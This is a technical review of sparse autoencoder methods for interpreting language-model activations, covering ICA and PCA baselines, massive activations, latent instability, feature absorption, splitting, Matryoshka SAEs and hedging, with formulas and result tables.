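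For the comparison with SAEs, Liu and Han used SAEBench, a suite of tests whose reliability is itself in dispute. One test is sparse probing, which might ask whether a news article is about world affairs. It works as follows:

1. Average each direction's activation over the tokens of every article.
2. Select the k directions whose averages differ most between world news and other articles.
3. Train a linear classifier on those k numbers and test it on new articles.

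ICA and PCA scores can be negative, so Liu and Han split each component into a positive and a negative half to match an SAE's one-sided latents. They averaged accuracy over eight datasets and two layers in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. ICA was competitive with publicly released SAEs in all three models and consistently beat PCA. ICA's result is more impressive because the SAEs offered far more latents to choose from. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, cutting an SAE down to a smaller dictionary did not help, and the reduced versions scored below ICA.

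This differs from the reconstruction results, where learned dictionaries did much better than PCA. A few ICA components can identify a topic even if they leave much of the activation unexplained. The better fit may also have helped. But Liu and Han used different models and a different test from Cunningham and colleagues, so it isn't clear how much of the original interpretability gap a better fit would close.

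A second SAEBench test removes the N directions most associated with a class and checks whether this affects the classifier for that class more than the others. ICA did better than the public SAEs when N was small or moderate, but the SAEs became more competitive as N grew. The project's website, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations* (Liu and Han, 2026), reports more unintended effects from ICA at N = 500. A full set of components for a GPT-2 layer has 1,536 halves, so removing 500 removes about a third of them.

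Liu and Han also had experts label 150 randomly chosen ICA components. The experts were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert then wrote sentences that should or should not activate each of those 127 components, and found 121 labels supported and six partly supported. The labels ranged from the word "after" to discussions of immigration policy. These are good results for such a simple method, but the audit covered only ICA components, so we can't use it to compare ICA with the other methods.

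ICA and SAEs find partly different directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the closest direction in a public SAE. In the examples they sampled, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.08 to 0.75, and most components had only a moderate match. The activation patterns also differed. In a sentence about visiting a bank, SAE latents mostly fired on one token or a short span, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

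### What the extra directions cost

PCA takes the least compute of the three methods, since it needs only a covariance matrix and its eigenvectors. ICA adds an iterative search for the best rotation. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2*, a public release, used about 5.5 million tokens and 20 iterations to fit 768 components in each layer. If every iteration passes over all the tokens, as in the standard algorithm, the fit processes about 109 million activations per layer.

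A small SAE doesn't necessarily train on more activations than ICA. Delisle and Tan trained theirs on 20,000 batches of 4,096 activations, or about 82 million, although each activation took more computation because the dictionary was larger. ICA uses far less data than the SAEs in large public collections such as *Gemma Scope*, each of which trained on billions of tokens.

ICA is limited to d components, however well it fits the data. Liu and Han therefore recommend it as a first look at a model, to help researchers decide which layers are worth training a larger dictionary on.

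## When one direction carries most of the variance

Delisle and Tan left PC1 out of their comparison of PCA and SAEs because, in the models they studied, PC1 mostly reflects a few extremely large values called massive activations. Because of these activations, the SAE latents whose removal harms the model most can be the least likely to reappear when a researcher retrains the SAE.

### A few enormous numbers

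*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a coordinate of an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the median was 0.2 and the largest value was about 2,600. Of the roughly 40,000 numbers in one layer's activations for a short text, at most four were massive. They always occurred in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In some other models, they also occurred on words such as "and" and "of".

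The model depends on these values but uses them as constants. When the researchers set the four values to zero, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set each value to its average over many texts, accuracy barely changed.

The constants affect attention. An attention head must distribute a total weight of 1 over the current and earlier tokens, so it always attends to something. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way for a head to do almost nothing, because it copies almost no information from that token. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalisation makes sinks possible by turning tokens with massive activations into sparse, nearly constant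 vectors.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to an early MLP, which produces them when one coordinate of its input passes a threshold.

One such token is enough to dominate the variance. If M is the squared length of the first token's activation and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the first token's direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first of 128 activations is 100 times as long as each of the others, that fraction is at least 10,000/10,127, or 98.7%. Subtracting the average activation, as PCA does, hardly changes the result.

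Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first layer's MLP output at the first token. The massive activations did not form, the attention sinks disappeared, and the activations no longer collapsed towards one direction.

Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, its share was 5% in the embeddings, 59% after the third layer and 93% after the fourth, and it fell to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, PC1's share never went much above 5%, so its dominance comes from training.

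### How a good score can hide a large error

How much error a good score can hide depends on PC1's share of the variance, s. The error along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest of the error, so their squared lengths add up:

FVU = s × FVU along PC1 + (1 − s) × FVU outside PC1

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total. Ignoring it gives

FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU / (1 − s)

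In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 held 99.888% of the variance. The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance, leaving an FVU of 0.00037. Dividing this by 0.00112 gives 0.33, so the SAE failed to explain 33% of the variance outside PC1. On test text, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2% for all nine models in the comparison, including these four:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Reported FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
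|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |

Qwen's SAE had the best reported score of the nine and the worst score outside PC1.

### Many ways to rebuild PC1

One latent pointing along PC1 and another pointing the opposite way would be enough to reconstruct it, but a TopK SAE has no reason to prefer that solution. Let u be the direction of PC1 and w any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. Suppose two latents have the decoder directions

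d₁ = cos θ u + sin θ w

d₂ = cos θ u − sin θ w

The w components cancel when both latents fire equally. If each fires at a/(2 cos θ), together they reconstruct a·u exactly. For example, with θ = 60° and a = 100, each fires at 100.

Another training run could use a different perpendicular direction, w′, in place of w. Its reconstruction would be just as good, but the cosine between any of its latents and any from the first run would be only cos² 60° = 0.25. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly they fire, so both solutions have the same loss. Small differences at the start of training can therefore determine which one the SAE learns.

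The cancellation also explains why removing one of these latents does so much damage. Without d₁, the reconstruction is

100 d₂ = 50u − 87w

It has lost half its component along PC1 and gained a large component along w, which the original activation didn't contain. This unwanted component would be even larger if the latents were closer to perpendicular to PC1.

Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 of these partly aligned latents, which they call tiles, in each SAE, about 1% of the living latents. To see why removing them was harmful, they took the 50 latents with the largest effects and removed only the part of each one's contribution perpendicular to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still caused 88 to 100% of the original damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. Most of the damage therefore came from breaking the cancellation, so a large ablation effect doesn't show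 that a latent represents something important to the model.

### The most important latents are the least repeatable

Delisle and Tan ranked the latents in each SAE by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then checked whether SAEs trained from different random starting points had a matching latent, meaning one whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Results were similar in four other models.

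The problem is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's top 300 latents, 60% were shared, more than the average for the whole dictionary. But researchers often study only the top few latents.

Part of the effect comes from setting latents to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each nonzero activation with another nonzero value from the same latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the figure only to 27.5%, so a different ablation method doesn't always solve the problem.

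An L1 penalty should help because partly aligned latents need a higher total activation. In the example above, the two latents have a combined activation of 200, while a single latent along PC1 would need only 100. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss and trained five SAEs on GPT-2 at each of several penalty strengths. At the highest strength, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

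With the penalty, the number of partly aligned latents per SAE rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, so the penalty didn't simply replace the tiles with one aligned latent. But 72% of the partly aligned latents now had a match in another run, up from 3%. The penalty seems to have made the SAEs divide up PC1 more consistently across runs.

ReLU SAEs, which are trained with an L1 penalty, shared 95 to 100% of their top 50 latents in every model tested. TopK, BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU shared far fewer when PC1 was dominant, and the results for Gated SAEs varied widely. The newer architectures avoid shrinkage by not penalising how strongly latents fire, but without that penalty many different solutions are equally good.

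### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to bypass PC1. They subtract the average activation and the PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add both back to its output. PC1 has to be added back because the model depends on it; fixing its coefficient at the average value raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

In the models where the top latents had been unusually unstable, the bypass raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstruction from the SAE with the bypass damaged its predictions 44% less than using an ordinary SAE's reconstruction.

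The bypass probably improves reconstruction because the SAE no longer has to use its latents on PC1. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of an ordinary SAE's 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1. The bypass also stores one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient. When Delisle and Tan allowed for this by training with 63 active latents instead of 64, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in reconstruction, and three other models kept 68 to 80%.

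Researchers who already have a trained SAE can get most of the gain in repeatability by leaving out any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removed less than 4% of live latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 were shared.

The new rankings were also more useful for changing the models' behaviour. In one test, Delisle and Tan copied the values of five latents from one sentence to another to make the model switch between "is" and "are". Latents from the original top 50 never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When they left the PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. However, the bypass changed average accuracy on sparse probing by less than one percentage point, and automated interpretability scores for the top latents rose in some models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

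### Models, layers and first tokens

PC1 was least dominant in the two Gemma 2 models, where ordinary SAEs, without the bypass, already shared 87% and 92% of their top 50 latents. PC1's dominance also varies by layer. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, it held only 11% of the variance, and ordinary SAEs shared 96% of their top 50 latents.

Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance from about 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stays at 99.7% because other tokens have massive activations too. Text length also matters because first tokens make up a larger share of short passages. In tests of a public SAE for Pythia-160M, PC1 held 88% of the variance with passages of 128 tokens but 33% with 2,049. Delisle and Tan used at most 128 tokens in their main experiments, so the effect may be smaller on longer texts.

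Among public SAEs, the error outside PC1 also varied relative to the reported error. It was typically only 2 to 5% higher for *Gemma Scope*, but about twice as high for *Gemma Scope 2*. For *Qwen Scope*, whose developers had excluded extremely long activations from training, it was typically about 99 times as high when measured on all tokens. After Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations, the two errors were almost equal at the early and middle layers tested.

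Even with the bypass, only 44 to 68% of all latents were shared between runs. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking is unstable, but not why so many other latents differ between runs.

### Dense latents in opposite pairs

Activations also vary on most tokens along directions other than PC1. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. These latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers both ends of one line. In Gemma 2 2B, one such pair reconstructed most of PC1.

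Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, explains the pairs of opposite latents by deriving the best solution for a quantity that varies along a single line. With an L1 penalty and almost perfect reconstruction, the total activation on a token is its distance from the SAE's learned offset, so the best offset is the median, which minimises the average distance. If the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of tokens, the median is that minimum, and one latent can cover everything above it. Otherwise, values fall on both sides of the median and the SAE needs two opposite latents, though more than two would never lower the loss.

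To check whether dense latents come from the model or from SAE training, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the subspace they span from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents, but removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the residual stream. Some track a token's position in the text, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Penalties that eliminate frequently firing latents, like the one used for *Gemma Scope 2*, may therefore discard real information.

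But the researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They also warn that because these latents fire together so often, an SAE may find the right subspace but divide it along the wrong directions.

### Whitening the activations first

Whitening, the first step of ICA, rescales every principal component to the same variance. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before passing them to an SAE, then reversed the whitening on its output. They trained 40 SAEs with and without whitening.

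| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Probing accuracy with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one class without affecting others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved probing for both architectures but worsened reconstruction. The last two measures improved significantly only for ReLU SAEs, which still scored below ordinary TopK SAEs on both. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction gets worse because whitening gives noisy directions the same importance as informative ones.

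Variance explained may also make whitening look more harmful than it is. When Delisle and Tan tried a version of whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B, the total error rose to 2.4 times its usual level, but the error outside PC1 fell by 39%, and the reconstruction did less damage to the model's predictions. In GPT-2, however, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by less than 2% and made the predictions slightly worse.

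## Splitting and absorption when one feature implies another

Hierarchy distorts an SAE even when no feature is unusually large and all feature directions are perpendicular. Suppose the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child is the word "short". Let p and c be their unit vectors, and let both features have strength 1. The activation for "short" is then p + c, which an SAE can reconstruct exactly in two ways. It can use separate latents for p and c, with a total L1 penalty of 2. Or it can use a single latent along (p + c)/√2, which has an activation of √2 and so a penalty of only about 1.41.

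The SAE could lower its loss in a similar way on French recipes, but only by adding a third latent, because French and cooking also occur separately. "Short" never occurs without its first letter, so the combined latent can replace the one for "short" without taking up extra room in the dictionary. The "starts with S" latent is still useful for words like "snake", but the loss is lowest if it doesn't activate on "short", an effect called absorption.

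As Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues show in *A is for Absorption* (2024), training can reach this solution gradually. They set the parent latent's encoder to p − δc and the child latent's decoder direction to c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On "short", the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, which gives

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is perfect at every δ. In their proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer without increasing the penalty, so the L1 penalty on "short" is 2 − δ. If the penalty includes this length, it is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Either way, the loss falls as absorption increases.

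A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption still helps it by freeing one of its k active latents to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on artificial features.

Absorption can occur even when the child feature doesn't always imply its parent. In another of their toy experiments, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 on an input containing the child and a parent of strength 1, and didn't fire on one where the parent's strength was 0.75.

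### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues' single base64 latent became three in their larger SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes these as latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text within base64. The reduction in L1 penalty is the same as before. A base64 latent plus a digit latent would add 2 to the penalty on every base64 digit, while one latent for "digit in base64" adds 1.41. Once the narrower latents cover every case, the general one has nothing left to reconstruct.

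Chanin and colleagues found a similar split in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fired on tokens starting with a capital L and another on tokens starting with a lowercase L. They don't consider such splits a serious problem, because a researcher can easily find both latents and use them together. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists and its top examples look right, even though it fails to fire on some tokens that fit its description.

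### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption using a feature whose correct value they knew for every token, its first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples in the form "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and used it as the ground truth for what the activations contained. For each letter, they picked the *Gemma Scope* latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

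They scored both with F1, which combines precision (how often the latent is right when it fires) and recall (how many of the correct tokens it fires on). No SAE matched the probe. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be precise but miss many tokens, while latents in SAEs with a high L0 fired on more of the correct tokens but also on wrong ones. The best L0 differed from letter to letter.

For example, in an SAE at layer 3, the "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating this latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other. The effect disappeared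 when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, which shows that the model was using first-letter information from the "short" latent.

They turned this into a general test:

1. Find the main latents for a letter, starting with the best one and adding another whenever it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This step allows for ordinary splitting.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
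3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on the correct letter's score, relative to the average score of the other letters.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe identified correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public SAEs and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied greatly between letters, but had no obvious pattern across layers. The researchers concluded that adjusting width or sparsity would not be enough to solve the problem.

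These rates are probably underestimates, since the test ignores main latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has moved the first-letter information to the end of the prompt, so ablations at the word itself have little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* instead projects each latent's contribution onto the probe direction and measures how much comes from latents other than the main ones. This score includes partial absorption, but it doesn't test whether the model uses what those latents contribute.

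### Why an optimal dictionary has no nested latents

Dorrell derives both splitting and absorption from a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty. Take two latents, A and B, whose decoder directions are at an angle θ. Let μ be B's average activation over all tokens, and suppose B is silent on at least some of them. For this pair, the condition is that, on the tokens where A is silent,

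lowest activation of B ≤ μ(1 − cos θ) ≤ highest activation of B

If the directions are perpendicular, the middle term is μ, so B must sometimes reach its overall average while A is inactive. Independent sparse features easily meet this condition. Suppose instead that A represents "dog" and B represents "labrador". B is zero whenever A is inactive, so the middle term must also be zero, which requires the two directions to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains two distinct latents where one fires only when the other does.

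Splitting avoids the problem by replacing "dog" with one latent per breed, so no two fire together. In Dorrell's account, absorption does the same, but with the general latent reduced to one extra category, "none of the other breeds".

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or code, which it had not been trained on. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active every time a grammatical latent fired. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derived it for an ideal code rather than one computed by an encoder. Still, it implies that the absence of nested latents in an SAE is weak evidence about whether the model represents hierarchies, since the training objective would remove nested latents anyway.

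### Matryoshka SAEs

If the objective causes absorption, changing the objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary as a series of nested ones. They choose a set M of sizes, and for each size m, the first m latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + auxiliary loss, summed over every m in M

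Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 latents and "short" comes later. If the parent latent does not fire on "short", the 1,000-latent reconstruction is missing p, which adds 1 to its squared error. The parent latent therefore has to fire, and the later latent only has to add c. This protects against absorption only when the parent is in an earlier group than the child. If they are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and absorption adds no reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch so that the groups vary.

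In an ordinary SAE trained on artificial features arranged in a tree, parent latents did not fire when their children were active, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. The researchers also trained ordinary SAEs of several sizes on a four-layer model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it.

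On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones at the same L0 and did better at sparse probing and at removing a chosen concept. Their performance on such tasks usually held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other architectures often got worse. But they left slightly more variance unexplained and took somewhat longer to train, with the added time depending on the number of nested dictionaries.

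Nesting doesn't guarantee that every run will produce the same general latents. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) note that latents can still be redundant or compound, and they try to find a stable core. After each training run, they keep the smallest set of general latents that accounts for 90% of the estimated effect on the model's next-token loss, then copy only those latents' encoder directions into a new run. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. This core may be reusable, but it makes up only about 0.3% of the dictionary.

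### A preregistered prediction that failed

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tried to predict when a hierarchy collapses. They use "absorption" for something different from Chanin's group: a family of children, such as apple, banana and pear, reduced to one latent for fruit. In their model, each child has the direction v + αr, where v is the shared parent direction and r is specific to the child and perpendicular to everything else. Every active latent costs λ. If k children are active, separate latents reconstruct them exactly at a cost of λk. A single parent latent costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent latent is cheaper when

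λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

Comparing the two costs directly on artificial data gave a threshold within 15% of this one in all 30 settings, which mostly confirms the algebra. SAEs trained on such data came close to the predicted transition in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test on 50 families of nouns in the language model Pythia-160M. They estimated a threshold for each family and measured collapse by how often the family's words shared the same most active latent. Before running the test, they registered a prediction that collapse would be less common in families with higher thresholds, and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, and a replication on Pythia-410M gave +0.49.

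They traced much of the failure to family size. In a family of K words, chance alone gives a score of about 1/K, so smaller families score higher. The estimated threshold also used K, the family's size, in place of k, the number of members active at once. After they subtracted the chance score, the correlations fell to nearly zero, which leaves no support for the original prediction.

Zhang and colleagues then developed another measure, the difference between how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a family's parent direction and how closely they match its children's directions. It gave correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They kept the procedure unchanged for new families and obtained −0.61 and −0.91. The pattern therefore generalises to new nouns, but they chose the measure after the first one had failed, and defined the parent direction differently at the two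 layers. It also measures decoder geometry, not whether a latent fires when it should, so we can't use it to predict when "starts with S" will miss a word.

### Compounds or recurring units

Splitting raises the question of whether any dictionary size gives the right units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They argue that SAEs don't find such a set.

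Leask and colleagues tested completeness by "stitching" latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's error, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If it increases the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the latent has to replace existing ones instead. They sorted latents into these groups by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were noticeably worse wherever that phrase occurred.

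A meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, can test whether latents can be divided. One trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of what distinguishes the latents did not break down into these simpler pieces.

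Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that if a model builds its activations from a fixed set of atomic features, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. Latents in a small SAE should then recur in every larger one. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in each of the five larger SAEs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

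Their theory also predicts that a parent lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. This happened for words starting with "a". The table shows how often the latent that best represented this prefix fired on words with four different second letters:

| Latents | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
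| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The smallest SAE had one latent for the whole family. The middle-sized SAE had latents that combined "a" with a particular second letter, and the largest had separate latents for the parent and its children. But the largest SAE also had 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 in the two smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs to 128, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

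Absorption can also show up in the decoder directions. If two children have absorbed the same parent, their directions are (p + c₁)/√2 and (p + c₂)/√2, which have a cosine of 0.5 even when p, c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular. The median cosine between the directions for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 with about 32,000 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, as one would expect if the parent had regained its own latent.

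The persistence result and the meta-SAE result can both be true. The recurring 70% is about 3,000 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so it is weak evidence about whether the other 98% are compounds. The two groups also scaled their SAEs differently. Leask's GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 98,304 latents while L0 stayed between 35 and 44, and the atomic theory predicts compound latents when L0 is too low.

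The theories differ more sharply about very large dictionaries. Dorrell shows that, under an L1 penalty, an SAE can keep lowering its loss by splitting the data into ever finer directions until each direction has its own latent. Peng and colleagues exclude such dictionaries by assuming that no small group of directions is nearly redundant. Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce this, and neither did theirs, yet their largest SAE for Google's embedding model contained 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Dorrell's condition doesn't apply directly to their SAEs, because a TopK SAE with enough active latents has no L1 penalty to reduce by merging a child with its parent.

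Embedding models are trained to represent the meaning of whole texts, so their features may be easier to separate than those in a residual stream, which must also support the next layer's computation. Chanin's results on residual streams are less encouraging, since absorption increased with width and a higher L0 made the first-letter latents less precise. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

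Researchers could test the two views by training SAEs of many widths on the same residual stream, once with L0 fixed and once with L0 rising, and running the first-letter test and a meta-SAE on each. The atomic theory predicts that, with enough active latents, absorption will decline in the widest SAEs and their decoder directions will stop breaking down into simpler ones. If the directions still break down however large L0 and the dictionary become, the results will favor Leask and colleagues' view. The test would also have to account for hedging, in which SAEs that are too narrow mix correlated features, and for differences between SAEs trained from different random starting points.

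## Merging and hedging when features overlap or fire together

An SAE can mix up two features even when neither implies the other. How it does this depends on how many latents it has and how many may fire at once.

### A latent for French recipes

In the earlier example of French and cooking directions 60 degrees apart, adding a third latent for French recipes reduces the L1 penalty on them from 2 to 1.73. This is an example of merging, in which an SAE learns a latent for a combination of features.

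Merging lowers the L1 norm by 0.27 on each French recipe here, and would lower it by 0.59 if the directions were perpendicular. Overlap therefore weakens the incentive to merge, while frequent co-occurrence strengthens it because the reduction applies to more tokens. Like absorption, merging also helps a TopK SAE by freeing an active latent.

When the merged latent fires, it already reconstructs the French component, so the French latent does not fire. This resembles absorption, since a researcher who used the French latent to detect French would miss recipes written in French.

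In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) argued that the L1 penalty could lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of individual features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* then demonstrated the effect on artificial data inspired by pairs of colours and shapes, such as (green, circle). With five colours, three shapes and all directions perpendicular, eight latents could represent every pair at a penalty of 2, but fifteen latents, one per pair, would reduce the penalty to 1.41.

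A thousand features form almost 500,000 pairs, and an SAE can use additional latents to represent such combinations. Widening the dictionary therefore doesn't necessarily bring the SAE closer to representing each feature separately.

### One latent for two features

A dictionary with too few latents has the opposite problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that when an SAE has no latent for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latents of correlated features. The paper calls this hedging and demonstrates it with an SAE that has a single latent.

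The artificial data contained two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each with strength 1 when active. In the basic setting, f₁ was active on 25% of inputs and f₂ on 20%. The latent learned f₁, the more common feature.

A short calculation shows what happens to f₂. Suppose the latent fires exactly when f₁ is active. Along the direction of f₂, the SAE can then add one fixed amount through its decoder bias and a further amount whenever the latent fires. The squared error is lowest when the totals match the average strength of f₂ with and without f₁:

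amount in the bias = P(f₂ without f₁)

amount in the latent = P(f₂ with f₁) − P(f₂ without f₁)

Here P(f₂ with f₁) is the probability that f₂ is active on inputs where f₁ is active, and P(f₂ without f₁) is the probability on all other inputs. These are the values for the four cases that Chanin and colleagues tested:

| Relationship | P(f₂ with f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | f₂ in the bias | f₂ in the latent |
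|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| f₂ implies f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The trained SAEs followed this pattern. When the features were independent, the latent learned only f₁, and the bias contained f₂ at strength 0.2. When they were correlated, the latent also learned a component of f₂ with the same sign as the correlation.

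Hedging reduces the SAE's error only slightly, by less than 2% of the error along f₂ in the positively correlated case. A stronger L1 penalty can outweigh this benefit, and the mixing disappeared when Chanin and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1. A latent that contains some of f₂ also tends to fire when f₂ is active alone, which adds to the penalty. A negative component of f₂ causes no extra firing, so a stronger penalty did not remove it. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features in both correlated cases, even at the weak penalty.

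### How hedging differs from absorption

Hedging and absorption can both make a latent look slightly wrong, but they have different causes:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
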